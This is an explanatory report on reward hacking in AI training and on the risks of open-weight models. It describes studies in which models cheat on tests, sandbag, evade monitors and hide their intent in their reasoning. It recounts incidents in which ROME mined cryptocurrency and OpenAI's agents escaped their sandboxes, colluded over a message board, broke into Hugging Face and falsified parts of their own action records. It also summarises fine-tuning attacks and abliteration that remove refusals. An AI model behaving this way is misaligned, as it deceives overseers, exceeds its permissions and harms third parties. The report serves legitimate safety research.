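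Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 of these stories and ran the training three times with each. A run counted as risky if the model did something harmful at least once. The 74.4% is an average over ten kinds of harm, from altering results to using up a computer's memory. Counting runs this way produces high percentages even when harmful attempts are rare. If one attempt in a hundred were harmful, 63% of runs with only 100 attempts would count as risky. The seven other models in the study scored between 3% and 29%.

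The study doesn't show that training made the models worse. Zhang and colleagues tracked one case over 60 training steps, in which the prompt explicitly told the model to leak data. Rewarding correct code made the leaks less common, because the model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, which failed the tests. When they also rewarded the model for following instructions, the leaks became more common.

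The more useful result for a developer in a hurry is that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, scored 3% when the story was in its prompt and 84% when it worked as an agent and read the same story in a file. Zhang and colleagues add that several public code bases for this kind of training don't isolate the model's code from the rest of the computer when they run it.

### How far the habit of cheating travels

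EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested whether models that learn some exploits go on to use others. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, if they learned to at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers therefore trained models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

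Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. When it didn't, gpt-oss-20B still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but the training had made only gpt-oss-20B much inclined to do so unasked.

Qwen 3 models will learn to cheat if the loophole is easy enough to find. For *Steering RL Training* (2025), a researcher trained the small Qwen3-4B on programming problems and told it only that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. The model could define that function itself, a loophole an engineer might leave by running the tests' set-up code before the model's code. In every run, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps. It cheated or tried to in 0.09% of cases before training and cheated in 79% afterwards, even though the test problems used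 other names for the function.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave more than 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Agents running on a small OpenAI model broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. Once a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

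In some setups, Vaid's agents also carried the habit to new problems. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Since the weights never changed, the effect could last only as long as the agents could see the earlier work. If agents shared such a record during a reinforcement-learning run, however, training could reinforce every copied cheat that passed and so build the habit into the weights.

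### Three remedies and what they cost

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three effective ways to counter the misalignment that comes from cheating in training: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating is allowed.

#### Preventing the cheating

Cheating in training can't make a model misaligned elsewhere if the model never learns to cheat, but someone has to find the loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the MiMo models, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but looked up the published repair and copied it. The developers collected such cases, had the model revise the faulty reasoning, and trained on the corrected versions. They also prepared the environments against cheating, tried to break them before the run, and audited attempts throughout it. A developer short of time would be tempted to skip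 this work.

A monitor can catch some of what the checks miss. In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing every attempt that a perfect monitor flagged kept cheating at about 0%, and the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Real monitors make mistakes, and with one that was right 90% of the time, the model still cheated in 15% of cases on average. Less accurate monitors also made the model a worse programmer, because they penalized some honest work. Accuracy isn't all that matters, since a monitor that read the model's internal activity stopped the cheating completely though it was right only 80% of the time.

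A model trained against a monitor may also learn to evade it, a risk that *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* sets out to study. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a method that needs no monitor. The method limits how far training can change the model's processing of the prompt but does not constrain the response. Cheating stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

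#### Varying the safety training

Anthropic found that safety training on ordinary chat prompts made its model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training therefore has to cover the kinds of work where the model might misbehave. That means building and grading agent tasks, which takes much longer than collecting chat prompts.

Dubiński and colleagues show how easily a developer could wrongly think the problem solved. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked it to format its answers like a piece of Python code, that rose to 25%. Training the model on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked better, reducing the rate under the Python prompt to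 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without that prompt. These were small experiments based on imitation, but they suggest that a developer should test a model on prompts that resemble its training tasks as well as on general questions.

#### Permitting the cheating

The easiest remedy is inoculation prompting. The developer adds one sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this task, and removes it before release. As in the insecure-code control, the reasoning is that a model that cheats with permission has not acted like an assistant that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced misalignment in their experiment by 75–90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

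Results in other studies vary. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with permission to cheat scored about as well on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts, which give this permission, and their highest rates on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption came from runs that used them. They tested the prompts on one small model, with the penalty on drift switched on.

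A developer might also hope that the cheating itself will stop once the sentence is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time in training and hardly ever afterwards. In *Steering RL Training*, the protection was modest and varied a lot between runs, and the model learned less programming. A model that spends its training cheating gets less practice at solving problems, so the developer may save time but lose some of the ability the run was meant to teach.

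The original prompt can also bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. After the model trained on its own responses, as in reinforcement learning, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when they put the same prompt back, but similar and opposite prompts had no effect. After it trained on another model's responses, the figure with the original prompt was 21.6%.

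Africa and Holmes try to fix this by replacing the English sentence with a new token that no user can type, and deleting the token before release. They tested this on a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the label was an English prompt, typing that prompt made 32% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.1% when the label was the new token. However, someone who has the weights can also run an automated search for prompts. Such a search brought back much of the bad behaviour in a Gemma model and some of it in an Olmo model, though it failed on Qwen.

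Inoculation prompting also works only if whoever runs the training uses it. Jose and Stastny tested a protection that a developer could build in before publishing the weights, in the hope that it would survive other people's training. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the researchers' combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the model's answers without breaking the link between cheating and bad character that it had learned in pretraining.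 They tried this on only one model and at one scale, but so far there is no evidence that a developer can inoculate a model before releasing its weights.

### Why the results differ

| Models | How they knew of the cheats | Cheating after training | Misalignment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Hints or invented documents | Pervasive | Strong, on all six tests |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Hints | Nearly 100% in runs that learned it | Clear increase |
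| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Hints or invented documents | Consistent | Patchy, mostly Frame Colleague |
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Hints | Learned under most settings | Some in 20B, very little in 120B |
| Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120B | Found them in training | Frequent | Almost none |
| OpenAI's o3, part of its training | Found them in training | Very rare | No misaligned persona |

The table suggests that being told about the cheats beforehand matters. A model that has read about "reward hacking" as a kind of behaviour may connect it with other bad behaviour, whereas a model that finds an exploit by chance may learn only a useful technique. This can't be the whole explanation, because hints alone were enough to cause misalignment elsewhere in Llama but barely affected gpt-oss-120B.

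The starting model probably matters too. Golechha and colleagues suggest that many open models have a weak sense of who they are, so their own cheating gives them less reason to conclude that they are bad. If so, the training that gives Claude a consistent character might also make misalignment spread further when something goes wrong. Recent models may also have read so much about otherwise harmless coding agents cheating that they no longer associate cheating with villainy.

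Researchers disagree about whether training on a wider range of cheats makes a model more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues expect that it would, since a model can't memorise every cheat and would have to learn a general habit. The June 2026 experiment had a wider range and found less misalignment. Its researchers wondered whether variety might instead teach a model separate tricks, but they doubted that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

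Some of the disagreement may come from how studies measure misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges marked gibberish, confusion and philosophical discussion from open models as misaligned, and replaced those judges with a single stricter one. Their most misaligned Olmo 32B also behaved better when the prompt said it was being evaluated. If misalignment appears only on prompts that resemble the training tasks, as Dubiński and colleagues found, a study that uses other prompts will miss it.

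Failed attempts are also less likely to be published. One researcher who commented on the June 2026 experiment knew of several earlier attempts to produce misalignment through learned cheating that had failed and were never published. The published results may therefore exaggerate how often such cheating leads to misalignment, at least with the methods outsiders can use.

### What open models let outsiders check

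With open weights, outside researchers can train a model to cheat, compare it with a control and examine its internal activity. Vaid measured activity inside Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was permitted. The activity scored 0.49 when the model saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. Without access to the weights, Vaid could only have inferred this from what the agents did and wrote.

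Such work doesn't need a large laboratory. In *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Wong puts the computing cost of the *Steering RL Training* experiments at $7,909, and another researcher reports that the published code reproduces the results. But small budgets usually limit researchers to small models. Golechha and colleagues could not afford to test models beyond 120 billion parameters, so they can't rule out that much larger ones would show more consistent misalignment.

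Some experiments also need more than the weights of a finished model. Golechha and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data and the versions saved at each stage, so the researchers could add their documents before any post-training. With gpt-oss, they had to start from models that OpenAI had already post-trained, which may be one reason those models changed less.

Golechha and colleagues released their trained models, environments, documents and test code, but not the training code, which depends on the institute's internal systems. The researchers who ran the June 2026 experiment published their trained models but share their environments only on request. They worried that a laboratory might collect public environments in bulk, fail to filter them, and train its next model on tasks designed to teach cheating.

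## Training runs in which models acted outside their tasks

Researchers who study cheating in training usually leave loopholes open on purpose. Two developers, OpenAI and a team affiliated with Alibaba, have described ordinary training runs in which models did things that nobody had asked for or planned to study. Both developers learned from security alarms how serious the problem was.

### ROME

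ROME is a model for programming and other work with software tools. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives its size as 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at any time. It is much smaller than a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the team's own paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), they took a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, continued its pretraining on programming material, trained it to imitate recorded attempts at tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks in simulated computers. ROME then solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, which is close to the scores of some models more than three times its size.

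During training, ROME used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was prompted or needed for its tasks.

The paper reports that the first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from training curves. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of security violations by the training servers. The team suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times in several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code.

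The paper explains the mining as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. That may be right, but its account of the episode offers little support for this explanation. Reinforcement learning consistently reinforces only behaviour that correlates with higher scores, and the mining didn't help with the tasks. The paper doesn't report whether attempts that included mining scored better than others, how many there were, or whether the model mined before reinforcement learning began. The model may instead have learned from its pretraining text what people do with powerful processors, and reinforcement learning may only have given it many chances to act on this.

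The team responded mainly with more training. It sorted the problems in its logs into harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not trust or audit. It then gathered and generated scenarios of each kind and built a system that hides them inside ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for example, the model might be able to finish faster by changing protected system files. The team produced example solutions that completed such tasks safely, for use in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also tightened restrictions on the model.

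ROME appears to be an open-weight model. The paper, published in December 2025 and revised in January, says "We release ROME", and both the paper and The Block call the model open-source. It is unclear when anyone could first download the weights. If they are public, they presumably come from after the extra safety training, since the paper describes that training as part of making the finished model. The paper also reports that ROME was already in use in a commercial product.

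### OpenAI's research runs

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models got out of the isolated computers on which they were being tested and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the download site Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same size that customers can use, also took part.

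The behaviour began in training, two months before the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a way to do it and tried to get online, but failed. On 12 May another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note asking whether others had it. Other agents found such notes and replied, and by 26 May the agents had an improvised message board and a working route to the internet.

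Some of these actions earned rewards. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post on a practice website with a particular last-updated time, but gave it no tool for setting that time. The agent took control of parts of the computer it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but has too many tasks and too much unstable infrastructure to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

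Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and training reinforced it. The overall rate of messages between agents that were supposed to work alone hardly changed, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that allowed agents to work together and rewarded them for it.

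This is better evidence than the ROME paper provides that training caused the behaviour, since the behaviour earned rewards and then became more frequent. But it comes from one run, which OpenAI chose and searched afterwards with monitors it had improved using what it knew of the incident. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The research model's training was also unusual because it took place during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, so the model could practise using both.

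### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the models attacked another company. The dates below come from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The finding did not reach the leaders who later handled the security problem |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
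| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over a shared software service | Took the service offline and closed the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Investigated, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The day after the tests resumed, agents were online again and had a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

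The company's responders on 27 June had already connected the scanning with the message board, but the leaders who took charge on 5 July were unaware of its significance because that knowledge hadn't reached them.

The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated them on work it considered riskier, mainly large training runs and its own use of coding agents. It now says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though an incident is easier to detect when one already knows what it looked like. Monitoring the July tests would also have come late, because the probing had been growing in training since the spring.

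### What drove the agents

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

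About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part, although most of the others may never have come across the board.

The trouble usually started with agents that had an impossible task. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code, but in some cases the flaw can't be used that way. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent stops once it solves its task, while an agent with a hopeless task keeps going and tends to take more risks as it does.

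Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the codes and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check this. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

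Wijk and colleagues differ somewhat from OpenAI on the motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, with overlap between the categories. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check the classification carefully. If it is right, hiding the answers better would address only the smaller part of the problem. The larger part, interest in the grader, resembles the growing attention to graders that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured in o3.

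The second influence was other agents. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% of them soon joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One noted that it was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The high rate of joining fits Vaid's finding that agents copy cheating they see others get away with, but it is less surprising here because these agents had chosen to stay on a board devoted largely to cheating.

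The agents often wrote about fooling the automatic grader but seldom about hiding anything from people. About 7% of those in the sample falsified part of the record of their own actions. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning still revealed the falsification. Both accounts may be accurate if the monitors use different logs, but a developer who relies on such records would want to know which ones a model can alter.

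The independent investigation did not cover how training produced any of this, or the earlier incidents in training, which began in May. Although outsiders have scrutinized the evidence about the agents' motives, the evidence about the training run comes only from OpenAI and has not been independently checked.

### The pause and what followed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted research use of its most capable models wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume one kind at a time. It also locked away the weights of the research model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned run until smaller runs gave it more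 evidence that the models behaved well. The incident was one reason for these measures. Another was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

The new monitoring uses simple detectors to read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which use more computing and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by kind of work.

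Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a whole training run than to the cost of producing the attempts, because updating the weights also takes computing. *Let It Flow* cites measurements in which producing the attempts accounts for roughly 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning. On that figure, monitoring would add about 14% to the cost of a run. This is a substantial sum for a large run, and a developer short of money or processors has a reason to leave monitoring out.

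OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert, so a model could continue for about an hour after the first detection. That would have been fast enough in July, when the first 50 agents took a few hours to gather on the message board and the attack took more than two days to start. It would be less effective against a model that can cause damage within minutes.

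In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to justify a risky activity. OpenAI called it something to build towards and admitted that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

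According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, with no internet access during training, and had resumed using them internally. It is unclear whether the run it had held back in August was among those that resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the models now train in an offline imitation of the useful parts of the internet, and that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers before relying on them. The models found ways to escape strengthened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. A design review by engineers alone might have missed these weaknesses.

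In November, OpenAI described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then, it no longer left every decision to staff who had half an hour to make it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

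### Were the runs rushed?

Neither case proves haste, because the published accounts mostly describe which checks were missing, without the reason.

The Alibaba-affiliated team had done a good deal of checking. Its paper describes simulated computers with individual limits on network access, and a reviewing agent that looked for tasks where a solution could pass every test and still miss the objective. Human experts also reviewed samples of the recorded attempts. Much of this work was meant to establish whether passing attempts deserved to pass. ROME's mining was unrelated to passing the tests, so even a perfect grader would have missed it. The team built its dedicated safety data only after the alarms, but that could equally have been because the behaviour surprised them, as they say it did.

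There is somewhat stronger evidence of haste at OpenAI. It restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. It also trained models on tasks it knew would sometimes be broken. But OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. It had also put its monitors where it thought the danger was greatest, and a slower company could have made the same wrong guess. The August pause shows that OpenAI could stop for two weeks when it wanted to, so a lack of time can't fully explain why it added certain checks only then.

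Both cases are public because the developers wrote about them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. A team without a firewall that reports violations, or without logs to compare with those reports, could have had a model like ROME and never found out. No one has repeated either run with the broken tasks removed or the monitoring switched on, which would show how much difference a careful run makes.

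### The same weights in a different setup

For the July tests, OpenAI left out the protections used in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a product, a model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and receives a system prompt, standing instructions that include staying within bounds. Filters block dangerous requests, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they happen.

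After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the production harness and system prompt, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. The experiments were preliminary, and because the claim is only that the rate "can" fall this much, the figure may be the best result rather than the typical one. Without the underlying rates, it is also hard to know how many break-ins would remain. The agents in July did not act independently. One agent's message was enough to start the main board, and one agent's discovery was enough to set off the attack. A hundredfold drop in the rate would therefore not necessarily have reduced the 700 attackers to seven. It might have prevented the incident, or only delayed it until another agent sent a similar message or made a similar discovery. The outside investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's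 safeguards work.

Despite these doubts, the result matters for open weights because everything that produced the drop lies outside the weights. Whoever downloads a model chooses the harness and writes the system prompt, and can easily run the model without the developer's instructions or filters. A company that connects a downloaded model to its own tools, with a one-line prompt and a generous budget for long tasks, unintentionally recreates several of the conditions of the July tests.

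Careful users can also recover part of the protection with little effort, because a developer who publishes weights can publish a recommended system prompt and harness with them. It is unknown whether another model would respond to these as well as OpenAI's did, and users can ignore them. The developer therefore has a reason to remove the tendency in training and to test the weights with minimal instructions, since the rates measured in its own product may be a hundred times too low for the released weights.

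Users also have to supply their own way to detect the model's misbehavior. In ROME's case, this was a cloud provider's firewall and a team that could compare the firewall's alerts with the training logs. At two bytes per parameter, ROME's weights would fit on an ordinary laptop's disk, taking up about 60 gigabytes, but someone running such a model alone is unlikely to have a similar firewall or team.

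## What changes once the weights are public

A developer who publishes weights can no longer withdraw the model, repair every copy or see how people use it, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on whether users want the problem fixed. Someone misusing a model wants it to do harm, but most users would be glad to get rid of a fault learned in training, such as a habit of cheating.

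Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make a similar distinction between misuse and accidents. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion, and OpenAI's July incident gives some reason to doubt it, since much of what restrained the models involved when they ran in OpenAI's products was outside the weights.

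### Withdrawal, repair and oversight

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could delete its download page, but existing copies would keep working.

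A developer may also have to withdraw a closed model for reasons other than a fault. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the copies on other people's computers. A developer that keeps a model closed can still withdraw it or publish its weights later.

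The developer of an open-weight model can train out a fault and publish a new version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, this helps only if people adopt it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version must repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and test the result, so it may put off the change for months. Most people affected by a fault want the repair, and the difficulty is reaching them. But someone who misuses the model has no reason to install a version that refuses more often.

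Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can replace the model for all its customers at once and keep records of use. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the host is often the developer. For these users, an open-weight model is not very different from a closed one. But anyone who wants to avoid oversight can rent processors and run a private copy.

With a closed model, the developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a private copy, and it can't trace an incident back to its source. It can't see faults either. If a downloaded model starts probing a company's network, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer will find out only if the company notices and reports it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even the developer of a closed model has a narrow view of what its customers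 build.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Filters and account controls run outside the weights, so a person with a private copy can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. A method called abliteration can also suppress refusals without training. Further training has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing.

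In February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI tested newer models in *Illusory Safety*. They fine-tuned one open-weight model and three closed ones that customers could fine-tune through the companies' own services: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, all four refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how willingly, specifically and convincingly a model answers such requests. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

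The open-weight model was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Murphy and colleagues write that R1's own protections are easy to remove. This is plausible, since nothing about R1's size protects it, but they had not yet fine-tuned the full 671-billion-parameter model. They had only tried prompts designed to talk it out of refusing, and found it somewhat less resistant to these than the other models.

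Closed models can also be compromised through fine-tuning, which weakens the case against open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It argues that restricting downloads does not address the more basic weakness, which is fine-tuning itself.

A company that sells fine-tuning can respond to the attack. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used on the closed models, though they know of no defence that is certain to stop better attacks. The company can also screen the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning. None of this is possible for a downloaded model, so they advise assuming that any model people can fine-tune is as dangerous as fine-tuning could make it. Developers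 can estimate that danger before release by doing malicious fine-tuning themselves.

A broader test gave similar results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, counting only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer, although the researchers tested nothing close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

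The requirement that the model keep its abilities matters. Without it, the highest-scoring attack made Qwen3-8B agree to everything but cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Similarly, one of Murphy and colleagues' altered models scored 93% but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore weaken the refusals, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

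These scores measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer would help anyone cause harm. Removing refusals adds no information or abilities to the model, so the danger depends on those it already has. Altering the largest models also takes skill and a lot of computing power, which Tse and colleagues think limits this risk mainly to well-resourced groups. But one group can do the work and publish the result, which weakens that limit. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

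### Abilities that appear later

A test before release can only show what a model does with the methods available at the time. In a forum discussion in early 2025, a commenter gave the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The commenter said that by February 2025 anyone could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 worked examples, which had not been possible when it came out.

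In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, a contest with only 30 problems. The model solved 8 problems (26.7%) before fine-tuning and 15 (50.0%) after. When they made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it solved 17 (56.7%).

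The result supports the commenter's general point, but not the claim about Llama-3-405B, which Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test. Cost would probably not have been an obstacle. Their training took about seven processor-hours, and a model with 13 times as many parameters would need very roughly 13 times as much processor time, which would cost a few hundred dollars. It is less certain that Llama would have improved as much. DeepSeek had turned smaller Llama models into reasoning models, but with far more data. Its comparable Qwen model learned from 800,000 examples and solved 72.6% of the AIME problems.

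The 1,000 examples also took a lot of work to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues chose them from a pool of 59,000, and models trained on less careful selections scored around 30 percentage points lower on the AIME. A Google reasoning model had written the solutions, so advances in closed models had made it possible to get more out of weights that were already public.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. That seems right, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics. This conclusion also supports Mowshowitz's argument that publishing a strong base model comes close to publishing its reasoning version.

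When a new method appears, a developer can retest both its closed and open-weight models, but if the results are bad, it can restrict or retire only the closed ones. The commenter therefore wanted to judge a release by how much computing was used in training and how well the model predicts text, because neither changes when new methods appear. Another participant doubted that policymakers would ever take up the text-prediction measure, and said that a limit on computing would come too late for Llama 3.

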